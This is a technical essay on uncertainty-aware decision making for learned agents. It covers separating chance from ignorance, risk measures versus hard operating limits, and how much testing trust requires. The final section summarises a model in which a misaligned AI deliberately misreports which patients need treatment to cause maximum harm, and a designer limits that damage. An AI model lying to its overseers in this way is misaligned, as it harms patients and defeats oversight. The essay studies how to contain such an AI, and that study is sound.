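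Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from a real video. The target was to stay at least 2 metres from people on average. A planner that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone, and a very cautious one never arrived. The self-adjusting planner crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds at its three fastest rates of adjustment, but collided at a slower rate. Even in the safe runs, the robot came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a person, because the target applied only to the average distance. The test covered a single scene, and the recorded pedestrians could not step aside for the robot.

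The stock-trading test is closer to the choice between acting and staying out. A simulated agent forecasts a range for the next price change. It buys if the whole range is above zero, bets on a fall if the whole range is below zero, and otherwise does nothing. Losses widen the range, so the agent stays out more often after a bad run. Over five simulated years, it kept its losses within the set limit with both good and bad forecasts, while an agent that traded on every forecast exceeded the limit.

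### Estimating the part that is chance

A threshold on aleatoric uncertainty requires an estimate of chance that excludes the agent's ignorance. A single network's predicted spread of returns mixes the two in unfamiliar situations. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements and colleagues separate them by comparing networks that all fit the data reasonably well. Variation in returns that the networks agree on is probably due to chance, while disagreement between the networks shows that the agent lacks knowledge.

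Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the $i$-th quantile of the return according to a network with parameters $\theta$. The two parts are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[E_\theta\, y_i(\theta)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = E_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\, y_i(\theta)\big].$$

For the aleatoric part, we average each quantile over the networks and then take the variance across quantiles. For the epistemic part, we take the variance across networks at each quantile and then average those variances over the quantiles. Here is an example with two equally plausible networks and two quantiles.

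| | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Variance across quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Network B | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Average of the networks | 2 | 10 | 16 (aleatoric) |
| Variance across networks | 4 | 0 | |

The aleatoric part is 16. The epistemic part is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. The four predictions 0, 10, 4 and 10 have a mean of 6 and a variance of (36 + 16 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 18, which is the sum of the two parts.

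The parts always add up in this way. Each prediction's difference from the overall mean is its difference from the average for its quantile, plus that average's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives two squared differences and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over all predictions because, at each quantile, the networks' differences from their average sum to zero. The first squared difference averages to the epistemic part and the second to the aleatoric part.

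The example also shows why one network is not enough. A and B have variances of 25 and 9, which average 17, but the aleatoric part is only 16. Clements and colleagues prove that a single network overstates the aleatoric part on average whenever the networks predict distributions of different shapes. Network A alone would stop the truck needlessly at a threshold of 20, and network B alone would let it go at a threshold of 12, when the pair would stop it.

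This bias affected behaviour in their experiments. They trained agents in a small grid with a cliff, where a path along the edge returned 4.8 on average but carried a risk of being blown off, and a safe path always returned 4. Two cautious agents subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. Both learned to take the safe path, but the one that used a single network's variance took longer and fell more often while learning.

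Hoel and colleagues compute the aleatoric part in the same way but measure ignorance as the variance of the networks' average returns. In the table, A averages 5 and B averages 7, so this variance is 1, and the parts add up to 17 instead of 18. The missing 1 is the networks' disagreement about the spread, which can be important. If one network predicts quantiles of 0 and 10 and another predicts 5 and 5, the first predicts a gamble and the second a certain return, but their averages are equal, so Hoel's measure of ignorance is zero. The formula of Clements and colleagues gives 6.25.

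Both methods rely on the networks disagreeing where they lack knowledge. If they all overestimate the return in the same way, the agent's estimated uncertainty will be too low. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a finite set of networks is not guaranteed to give meaningful estimates in extreme states. Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, criticise variance-based estimates as local and possibly biased. They instead train one network to output its own uncertainty, and calibrate the return quantiles against the observed reward plus the network's estimate of later returns. This method matched or beat earlier methods on small Atari-style games and learned faster, but a high game score does not show that the agent correctly distinguished randomness in the game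 from its own lack of knowledge.

### Chance for one truck, ignorance for another

Suppose two trucks approach a corner that hides any oncoming car. One truck has only its roof sensors, while the other can also request an image from a roadside camera. Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, uncertainty about a hidden car is due to chance for the first truck but to ignorance for the second, because the second can reduce it by requesting the image.

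*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$, the variance of the outcome $Y$ given the inputs $x$, so it depends on what $x$ contains. The paper counts all other uncertainty as epistemic. If $x$ contains only the roof sensors' data, the return of "go" has a variance of 36. If $x$ also contains a clear camera picture, the picture shows whether "go" will return 10 or −10, and the variance is 0. A well-trained agent's uncertainty threshold would adapt to this difference, but a fixed rule against blocked views would stop the truck with or without the camera picture until someone rewrote the rule.

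Whether uncertainty is reducible can also change while the truck is moving. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of conflicting definitions, gives the example of a chatbot whose uncertainty about the right answer is reducible while it can still ask follow-up questions, and becomes irreducible when it decides to stop asking. Similarly, a truck that creeps forward can reduce its uncertainty until it commits to crossing. Designers therefore have to decide when to apply the threshold, because a truck that checks it 50 metres away may stop for a car that it could have seen from the line.

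Researchers also disagree about how to classify error that comes from the choice of model. If a designer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data arrives. The review on ICLR Blogposts finds that some researchers call this error aleatoric, because the chosen model can't remove it, while others call it epistemic, because a better model could. The second view seems more useful for setting an operating limit. If a truck stops at a corner because its network is too simple, it needs a better network, and calling the error aleatoric would hide that.

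Even when an event is random, we don't know its odds exactly. Li, in *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, and more records improve the estimate. The truck's 10% is also an estimate, and it is more reliable if it comes from 200 cars in 2,000 approaches than from 2 cars in 20.

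### Can agents separate the two in practice?

In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The review on ICLR Blogposts reports that the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 in every method. An input that scored high on one almost always scored high on the other, so having both added little. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which only the epistemic ones are supposed to detect. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a similar problem outside computer vision, with a correlation of 0.91 for one method.

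Some correlation is to be expected because, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes, noisy cases are often also rare in the training data. An agent can therefore face more randomness and know less in the same situation. Researchers need to know the true values to find out how much of the correlation is error.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how well 17 methods estimate uncertainty from chance (aleatoric) and from limited data (epistemic). They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the true amount of each kind. The methods were noticeably better at estimating aleatoric uncertainty. Rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and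 from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

The true values of the two kinds of uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42 when the team measured ignorance by how much the plausible explanations of the data differed. By that measure, most methods' estimates were at most 0.15 more correlated than they should have been, a much milder problem than the 2024 results suggested. The excess was larger when the team also counted a model's systematic errors as ignorance, and most methods largely missed those errors.

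Training the epistemic and aleatoric estimates separately seems to help. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to predict its own reducible errors and another to predict how ambiguous the labels are. Across five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making predictions worse. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate rose with the model's errors, while the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with disagreement among human labellers. These results are better evidence that the estimates measure the right things than a low correlation between them alone. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation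 of only 0.048 between its two estimates in object tracking, but uncorrelated estimates can both be wrong. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation were not necessarily the most accurate.

Epistemic uncertainty estimates can miss unfamiliar situations. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether their epistemic estimates could pick out red ones. The two methods that had done best against the known truth scored about 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the same methods scored only about 0.53 and 0.55 when the comparison was limited to red and white wines equally far from the training data. The remaining red wines differed in how their features combined. A truck could face the same problem at a junction where each vehicle looks ordinary but the combination is new.

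All of these tests concern predictions from fixed data. An agent that learns by trial and error has a harder task, because its experiences are not independent of one another and its target changes as its policy improves. The results are therefore more likely to overstate the quality of a driving agent's estimates than to understate it.

### What errors do to a threshold

The truck will stop unnecessarily if it overestimates aleatoric uncertainty, and go when the designers wanted it to stop if its estimate is too low. Good rank correlations don't prevent either error, because they only show that a method puts situations in roughly the right order, and a threshold of 25 also requires the numbers to be about the right size. A method that ranked every junction perfectly but halved every variance would score the blocked corner at 18 and let the truck through. Designers therefore need to set the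 threshold using the agent's own estimates in situations where they know how often things went wrong.

Mistaking chance for ignorance is more dangerous than mistaking ignorance for chance. Suppose the truck stops for either kind of uncertainty, and engineers use its label to decide what to do next. If the truck labels ignorance as chance, the engineers may see no point in collecting more data, and a temporary restriction becomes permanent. If it labels chance as ignorance, they collect data and retrain it. The epistemic estimate then falls, as it should with experience, and the truck starts to cross at the corner even though a hidden car still appears there one time in ten.

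Labelling uncertainty correctly as chance or ignorance matters even more if only one kind triggers the fallback. For example, a truck that uses a risk measure for chance and stops only for ignorance will not stop if it mistakes ignorance for chance.

If an agent only needs to decide whether to stop, its designers can avoid part of the problem by putting the threshold on total variance, which is 18 in the two-network example however the agent divides it. Another option is to stop the truck when either estimate is too high, as Hoel and colleagues do in their combined agent, which acts only if both variances are below their thresholds. The truck can then stop for a danger that shows up in only one estimate, but it will also make more unnecessary stops.

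## The argument that a risk measure makes such limits unnecessary

Unnecessary stops cost time, and a truck that ranked its actions by a good risk measure would stop only when stopping scored best. The case for doing without a separate limit has four premises:

1. A suitable risk measure already counts the harm that chance can do.
2. Removing options can never raise the best achievable score on the right objective.
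3. Uncertainty is not harm.
4. Stopping or handing over has risks of its own, which a risk measure can weigh and a bare limit ignores.

If all four hold, a limit either forbids actions that the agent would have rejected anyway, which changes nothing, or forbids the best action, which does harm.

The evidence for the first premise is how the risk measures behave. A truck that optimises CVaR with a small enough α, for example, slows down at blocked corners without any rule about them.

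### Removing options

The second premise has a one-line proof. Let $A$ be all the actions, $B$ the ones a limit allows, and $\rho(a)$ the score of action $a$. Then

$$\max_{a \in B} \rho(a) \le \max_{a \in A} \rho(a),$$

because the best action in $B$ is also in $A$. At α = 0.7, for example, "go" has a CVaR of about 7.14 and "slow" still scores 7, so a limit that forbids "go" costs the truck 0.14.

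The proof is about the best score an agent could achieve, and that score is worth having only if the objective is correct. An actual agent achieves it only if its model of the world is correct and it keeps the same objective from start to finish. The truck that applied CVaR afresh at each step dropped its plan at the blocked corner, and removing the option to slow down would have raised its score for the whole trip from 7 to 8. Gagne and Dayan note that such inconsistent agents may need burdensome ways of committing themselves in advance.

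### Three gambles

To test the third premise, suppose an agent can accept a gamble or take a fallback worth 0. A limit lets it accept the gamble only if the variance of its returns is below 12.

| Gamble | Average | Variance | Variance limit | CVaR at α = 0.05 | CVaR agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 10 or 30 | 20 | 100 | Blocks it | 10 | Accepts |
| −5 for certain | −5 | 0 | Allows it | −5 | Takes the fallback |
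| 1 with probability 0.999; −100 with probability 0.001 | 0.899 | about 10.2 | Allows it | about −1.02 | Takes the fallback |

The limit is clearly wrong about the first two gambles. Even the worse outcome of the first beats the fallback, and the second is a guaranteed loss. Whether it is right about the third depends on how cautious the agent should be.

Moving the threshold doesn't help. The first gamble has a higher variance than the third, so any threshold low enough to block the third also blocks the first. The certain loss passes every threshold above zero.

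Unpredictability may be a harm in itself. For example, people waiting for a delivery may prefer a certain wait of 40 minutes to an even chance of 10 or 60. If so, the designers can subtract a penalty for unpredictability from the return, and the agent will take it into account.

The third premise is less damaging to a chance constraint. If harm means any return below 0, a 1% cap on its probability allows the first gamble and blocks the second. It also allows the third, which a 0.05% cap would block. Neither cap depends on the size of the loss.

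### Hard rules that optimise risk

Some hard rules are equivalent to limits on a risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a cap on the probability of harm is the same as a cap on VaR. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) explain a less obvious case.

Suppose an engineer programs the truck to list the situations that might lie behind the parked vehicles, leaving out only situations whose combined probability is at most α. This list is a *prediction set*, meaning that it contains the true situation with probability at least 1 − α. The truck then chooses the action whose worst result across the list is best, regardless of how likely each listed situation is.

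Simeone proves that, with a well-chosen list, this rule picks the action with the highest VaR, here the largest return the agent can count on with probability at least 1 − α:

$$\max_a \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(a) = \max_{C:\,P(s \in C) \ge 1-\alpha}\; \max_a\; \min_{s \in C} u(s,a).$$

Here $C$ is the prediction set, $s$ is the true situation, and $u(s,a)$ is the return of action $a$ in $s$. The proof has two steps.

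1. Take any allowed set and any action. Whenever the true situation is in the set, the action returns at least its worst result there. That happens with probability at least 1 − α, so the action's VaR is at least that worst result. The right-hand side therefore can't exceed the left.
2. Take the action with the highest VaR, and call that value $v$. Let the set contain every situation in which the action returns at least $v$. By the definition of VaR, this set has probability at least 1 − α, and the action's worst result in it is at least $v$. The left-hand side therefore can't exceed the right.

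At the blocked corner, a hidden car has probability 0.1. With α = 0.05, the list must include the car, so the worst result of "go" is −10 and the truck slows down. With α = 0.15, the car can be left off the list, so the worst result of "go" is 10 and the truck goes. Maximising VaR leads to the same two decisions. If the truck kept the car on its list at α = 0.15, it would slow down and get a certain 7, so a badly chosen list is still safe but lowers the return.

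Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved the original version of this result. They also built Risk-Averse Calibration, a method that constructs the sets from recorded cases without knowing the true probabilities. Its guarantee holds on average over all the situations an agent meets, so a truck could fail more often than α at blocked corners if it failed less often elsewhere. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach by giving each action its own prediction set, which matters when other people react to what the agent does.

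The equivalence carries over VaR's main weakness. In the third gamble, the loss of 100 has a probability of only 0.001. At α = 0.05 the best list leaves it out, and the agent accepts the gamble as if a gain of 1 were certain.

Penalties can also partly replace constraints. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the harm so far to the agent's state and penalises the agent for exceeding a budget. A penalty of zero leaves the agent unconstrained, an infinite penalty gives a worst-case rule, and the paper proves that other settings can reproduce limits on VaR or CVaR.

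But an ordinary finite penalty can fail to reproduce even a simple rule. In an example from *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure a step later. The rule allows the risky action one time in ten. The discount factor is 0.1, so a penalty of 10 for failing counts as 1 when the agent chooses. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores 0, so always taking the risky action scores as well as obeying the rule. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, gives a similar counterexample and concludes that finite penalties can't in general preserve both the original objective and a hard constraint.

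*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends measuring harm separately from reward, and maximising reward only among policies that keep harm within a set limit. This is still optimisation, but it includes a limit. The equivalences therefore show only that some limits already do what a risk measure does, whereas the argument needs every limit to be unnecessary.

### Ranking the fallback

An agent can also treat stopping or asking for help as one more action. Simeone's set of actions may include abstaining, which designers can score with a fixed penalty or with the value of whatever happens after the handover. The truck would stop at the line whenever the delay and the risk of a rear-end collision were preferable to the risk of crossing. The CVaR agent chose among the three gambles in the same way.

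*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses an invented example to show that a fallback can be more dangerous than it looks. A car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it slows down, some of them may think it is letting them cross. The severity of a collision is the square of the speed at impact.

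| Car's action | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Severity if one does | Average severity | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slight delay to traffic |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Discomfort and a longer delay |
| Keep speed but move over | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 metre out of position in its lane |

A limit that made the car slow gently near pedestrians would make a collision ten times as likely. Each collision would be less severe, but severity averaged over all outcomes, including those without a collision, would still be almost eight times as high. An agent can't detect this if its rule never compares the fallback with the alternatives. Too much caution also has a drawback when nobody is in danger. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), on the regulation of automated driving, notes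 that overly cautious vehicles reduce mobility, which is what people want them for.

The objection to the fourth premise is that an agent may rank its fallback badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let language models decline to answer questions and raised the penalty for errors. On two sets of hard questions, the models kept answering when their stated confidence implied that they should abstain. Telling them explicitly to take their uncertainty into account made almost no difference. Because the fault here is that the models didn't act on their confidence, a separate program could correct it by reading that confidence and making the choice for them, using either a risk measure or a limit.

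### Which measure, and how cautious?

The first premise depends on the designers having a "suitable" risk measure, and people disagree about which measure is suitable. Wongpiromsarn's example comes from work on *rulebooks*, lists of rules in order of priority. Each rule has a score for how badly an action violates it. A *risk-aware* rulebook also gives each rule its own risk measure $\rho$ and threshold $\gamma$, and counts only the risk above the threshold, $\max(\rho - \gamma, 0)$. Actions below the threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, so the agent uses lower-priority rules to choose between them.

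In the pedestrian example, avoiding collisions comes first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come last, with neither ranked above the other. Each of the four actions is best under some standard.

| Standard for collisions | Standard for lane position | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at most 0.1% | Any | Keep speed |
| Probability below 0.1% | Less than 1 metre off | Brake to a stop |
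| Probability below 0.1% | 1 metre off is acceptable | Keep speed but move over |
| Worst-case severity of at most 200 | Less than 1 metre off | Slow gently |

Changing α alone can also reverse a ranking. If the car can only keep its speed or slow gently, keeping its speed has the better average, but slowing gently has the better CVaR once α falls below about 0.0013, because the measure then covers little except the collisions. Wongpiromsarn concludes that there is "no universally best AV trajectory" and cites evidence that people disagree about the best way to drive. In an example from Godbout and Durand, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 call for three different actions in the same state.

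Engineering standards typically define safety as freedom from "unacceptable" or "unreasonable" risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*. This doesn't settle the question, because some readers take the definition to mean no risk at all and others take it to mean a sufficiently low risk. Wang and Chapman think the right way to assess risk depends on the application.

Designers have to choose numbers for limits too. The CVaR agent accepts the third gamble once α exceeds about 0.101, but lowering the variance limit from 12 to 10 also reverses its result. Majumdar and Pavone imagine regulators one day requiring officially approved measures, which would at least make the choice public. So having to choose a number doesn't favour limits over risk measures, but it does weaken the second premise, which concerns the best score on the *right* objective. If reasonable people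 disagree about α, they can't use the proof to determine whether a particular limit lowers that score.

Rulebooks can also combine the two approaches. A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), describes an algorithm that works down the list of rules. At each rule, it keeps only the policies that meet the rule's threshold or, if none does, those that come closest. A collision rule can therefore work as a hard limit in ordinary traffic and as an objective in an emergency, when every option is dangerous. Unlike an agent that adds everything into one return, the algorithm never accepts a collision risk above the threshold in exchange for comfort.

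### Rare losses and few cases

Even if everyone agreed on CVaR at 0.05, the agent would still have to estimate it. With 1,000 recorded outcomes, the usual estimate is the average of the worst 50. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) note in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that fewer observations contribute to the estimate as the level becomes more extreme.

If an agent learns about the third gamble from 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the loss. The agent would then estimate a CVaR of 1 instead of −1.02 and accept the gamble. A variance limit would also fail, because the estimated variance would be 0. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a simulated car, which drove into a hazard until its data included a crash.

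Löhr and colleagues propose replacing the single estimate with a *credal set*, the set of all probability distributions that the data leave plausible. The agent then picks the action that does best under the worst distribution in the set. They judge how plausible a distribution is by comparing its fit to the data with that of the best-fitting distribution.

In the third gamble, the best explanation for 1,000 trials without a loss is that losses never happen. But a loss probability of $p$ would produce the same record with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. If we keep every $p$ for which this is at least 0.05, the set runs from 0 to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the CVaR of the gamble is about −5, so the agent takes the fallback even though it has never seen a loss.

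A credal agent's caution depends on how its designers build the set. If they use a more general formula from Simeone's notes, at 95% confidence, the set includes loss probabilities of up to about 4.7% after the same 1,000 trials. The gamble's worst-case average is then about −3.7, so even a risk-neutral agent would refuse it. Designers who use a credal set with CVaR have to choose two levels of caution, one for chance and one for ignorance, and people can disagree about both.

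Pérez Mendoza and Godin instead use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the largest observed losses and extends it to rarer ones. They used it to train neural networks to hedge, meaning to make trades that offset possible losses. These networks behaved much like ordinary CVaR networks in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios. The method should suit losses that range gradually from small to large, as market losses often do. It would not help with the third gamble, which has no medium-sized losses from which to extend the curve.

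### Errors that an optimiser finds

An agent that chooses the action with the highest score is especially likely to choose one that its model overrates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that we can adapt to a truck choosing its speed.

Speed ranges from 0 to 1. The true return rises steadily to 100 at a speed of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a speed of 1. The truck's model is a straight line through zero, fitted to unlimited data from every speed. Its typical error is about 6 points. But the line keeps rising, so the truck chooses a speed of 1, where the model predicts 99.5 and the true return is 0.

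With a limit of 0.9, the truck chooses 0.9 and gets about 91, whereas without the limit it gets 0. The inequality behind the second premise still holds, because the limit lowers the best achievable return from 100 to about 91. A threshold on epistemic uncertainty would not have caught the error, because data are plentiful at every speed and every line fitted to them would be the same.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Bastani and colleagues simulated placing refugees in cities, with outcomes designed so that no policy could beat random assignment. A standard method of optimising and evaluating placements still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also surveyed 55 papers on data-driven decisions and found that 53 used evaluations open to this error. Neither accurate, well-calibrated models nor separate data for choosing and evaluating a policy prevented the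 error.

Designers have ways to reduce the damage. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates a policy by reweighting recorded outcomes to reflect the policy's choices, instead of relying on the model's predictions. This requires past decisions that varied enough to include those choices, and a truck company can't try dangerous speeds at random in traffic to get that variation. Credal sets help when data is scarce. Simeone shows that if the set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, there is at most a 5% chance that the chosen action's true average return falls below the worst-case value the agent calculated.

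Robust methods of this kind can still fail if the model has the wrong form. Bastani and colleagues make this criticism of the few papers in their survey that used robust optimisation. In the speed example, unlimited data would shrink the set of plausible straight lines to one, and a robust truck would also choose a speed of 1. The limit of 0.9 works because it does not come from that line. The designers would need to base it on something else, such as braking tests, because guessing a limit of 0.3 would have reduced the truck's return to about 30.

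## The argument from limited explainability and trust

An engineer can set a truck's top speed from braking tests without understanding the truck's model. That makes limits attractive to people who have to decide whether a learned agent may operate around others. Their argument has four premises:

1. People cannot inspect why a learned agent judged a gamble acceptable.
2. Where chance plays a large part, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether the decision was good.
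3. An agent should have to demonstrate its reliability before anyone lets it gamble with other people's safety.
4. People who do not understand an agent can still state, check and enforce an operating limit.

The conclusion is that agents should stay out of situations with high aleatoric uncertainty until they have earned trust. Someone can accept this and still agree that a perfect risk measure would lead to better decisions than a limit, because the problem is knowing whether a particular truck has such a measure.

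### What people can see of a decision

If a quantile agent goes at the blocked corner, its engineers can check its predicted return distribution to confirm that "go" had the best score, but they cannot find out why the network put the chance of a crash at 10% rather than 30%. In *IXDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) describe this as the general problem with learned agents: the agent always selects an action, but nobody can retrieve the reasons from its model.

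For each step of a recorded run, Sequeira and Gervasio's toolkit calculates how strongly the agent preferred its chosen action, how much its predicted returns varied (stochasticity) and how closely several separately trained models agreed about what would happen next (familiarity). They suggest that a good time for a person to step in is when familiarity is low.

One of their results is a problem for anyone who wants to limit aleatoric uncertainty. They recorded 1,000 runs of an agent playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In 70 of the runs, the agent broke through at both sides and the ball bounced along the top of the wall, destroying it from above. This group had the highest average score and the highest stochasticity. But all 70 runs scored exactly 359 points and lasted exactly 740 steps, so chance probably didn't play a large part.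 Sequeira and Gervasio think the likely reason for the high stochasticity is that the agent's moves have no effect while the ball is above the wall, so it receives different rewards in what looks like the same situation. A threshold on stochasticity could have stopped the agent during its best runs.

A serious objection is that an uncertainty threshold relies on the same network as the decision it is supposed to restrain. If people can't tell why the network accepts a gamble, they can't tell why it estimates a variance of 20 either. The fourth premise therefore supports limits triggered by conditions people can observe, such as a blocked view, much better than it supports a cap on estimated variance. A police officer could check whether a truck had crossed at a blocked corner, but not whether its estimated variance had been below 25.

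Defenders of thresholds can reply that engineers can test an estimate without understanding it, by comparing the predicted spread with the actual spread over many crossings. This is a good reply for familiar junctions, where engineers have the data.

People can also get to know an agent by watching it, but their impression depends on what they are shown. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) showed study participants short video summaries of game-playing agents with different strengths and weaknesses. Summaries that showed only good moments or only bad ones could give people the wrong expectations of an agent's performance. Clips of both common and rare situations gave a more accurate impression. A company that shows people its truck's best crossings may therefore increase their trust without giving them better reason for it.

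### How many trials trust takes

Suppose a company's truck runs one of two driving policies, and the company considers them equally likely. The better policy fails on 1% of crossings and the worse one on 2%. After one clean crossing, the probability that the truck has the worse policy falls from 50% to 49.7%. After a hundred clean crossings, it is still about 27%. A single failure at the start would raise it from 50% to 67%, but even the worse policy fails only once in 50 crossings on average.

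To compare two policies directly, the company can run each of them $n$ times and count the failures. If the true failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of trials is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good policies would appear to differ in only 5% of such tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 trials of each policy. Those trials would include about 70 failures, so if a failure is a crash, the company can't run the trials on a public road.

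In a nearly deterministic situation, where one policy almost always fails and the other almost never does, four trials of each are enough to tell them apart at the 5% level. If the policies were equally good and four of the eight trials failed, all four failures would belong to the same policy only about 3% of the time (1 in 35).

The connection with aleatoric uncertainty is clearer if the company compares average returns. It then needs about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ trials with each policy, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the returns and $\Delta$ is the difference the company wants to detect. At the blocked corner, "go" has a variance of 36, so detecting a difference of 1 takes about 565 crossings with each policy. If the variance were 0.36, it would take about 6.

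However, reliability is also hard to test when failures are rare, even though outcomes then vary little. Telling a failure rate of 25% from one of 50% takes only about 55 trials of each policy, while telling 1% from 2% takes over forty times as many. One policy fails twice as often as the other in both comparisons, and outcomes are much less predictable at the higher rates. A limit based only on variance could therefore keep the truck out of places where a bad policy would soon be obvious and let it into places where one could go unnoticed for years.

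Engineers can also learn more from each crossing if they check the agent's predictions instead of counting its successes. They could collect every corner where the truck predicted a 10% chance of a hidden car. If a car was there at 200 of 1,000 such corners, the truck's estimates were much too low. A single outcome is weak evidence because of chance, but people can still evaluate an agent over many decisions.

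### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The case for demanding reliability before letting a truck in rests on who benefits and who bears the risk. The truck's owner gains the time saved at the corner, while the driver of the hidden car bears much of the danger and never agreed to it. Deliveries are late if the authorities wrongly keep out a reliable truck, but people get hurt if they wrongly let in an unreliable one.

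But the standard of proof has to be achievable. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that a truck crashes on fewer than one crossing in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 crossings without a crash. We don't ask for this much evidence from human drivers. A driving test can't distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, yet new drivers are allowed to cross at blocked corners the next day. One reason to treat the truck differently is that examiners have long experience of how people drive after passing the test, whereas a newly trained network may fail in ways that no human driver would. This justifies asking for more evidence from the truck, but it doesn't determine how much.

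*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) formally models how much to delegate when trust is uncertain. In the model, a designer decides which patients to treat. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. The designer knows what share of each subgroup needs treatment, but not which patients do. An AI might know which patients do. The designer can give the AI an extra attribute that divides the patients into groups, and the AI then reports how many in each group need treatment.

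The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or misaligned and tries to do as much harm as possible. A misaligned AI can lie only in ways that fit the share the designer already knows. The designer scores each option as $w$ times its worst-case payoff plus $1-w$ times its best-case payoff. One can read $w$ as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

Take a subgroup in which 40% of patients need treatment.

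| What the designer gives the AI | Best case | Worst case | Best option when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that splits patients 40/60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that isolates just under 20% | about 0.2 | about −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

In the best case for the 40/60 split, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. In the worst case, the patients are split the same way, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This fits the known total, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the 60% of patients who don't need treatment.

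The smaller attribute prevents that lie. The designer would treat the larger group, which now contains just over 80% of patients, only if the AI reported that at least half of them need treatment. That would mean more than 40% of all patients need treatment, which the designer knows is false. The AI can now influence treatment only in the isolated group, which contains just under 20% of patients.

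This supports the fourth premise well. The designer limits the damage using a known total and the size of a group, without understanding anything about how the AI works. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of them from the rest, even the most malicious AI can cause at most 1% to be mistreated.

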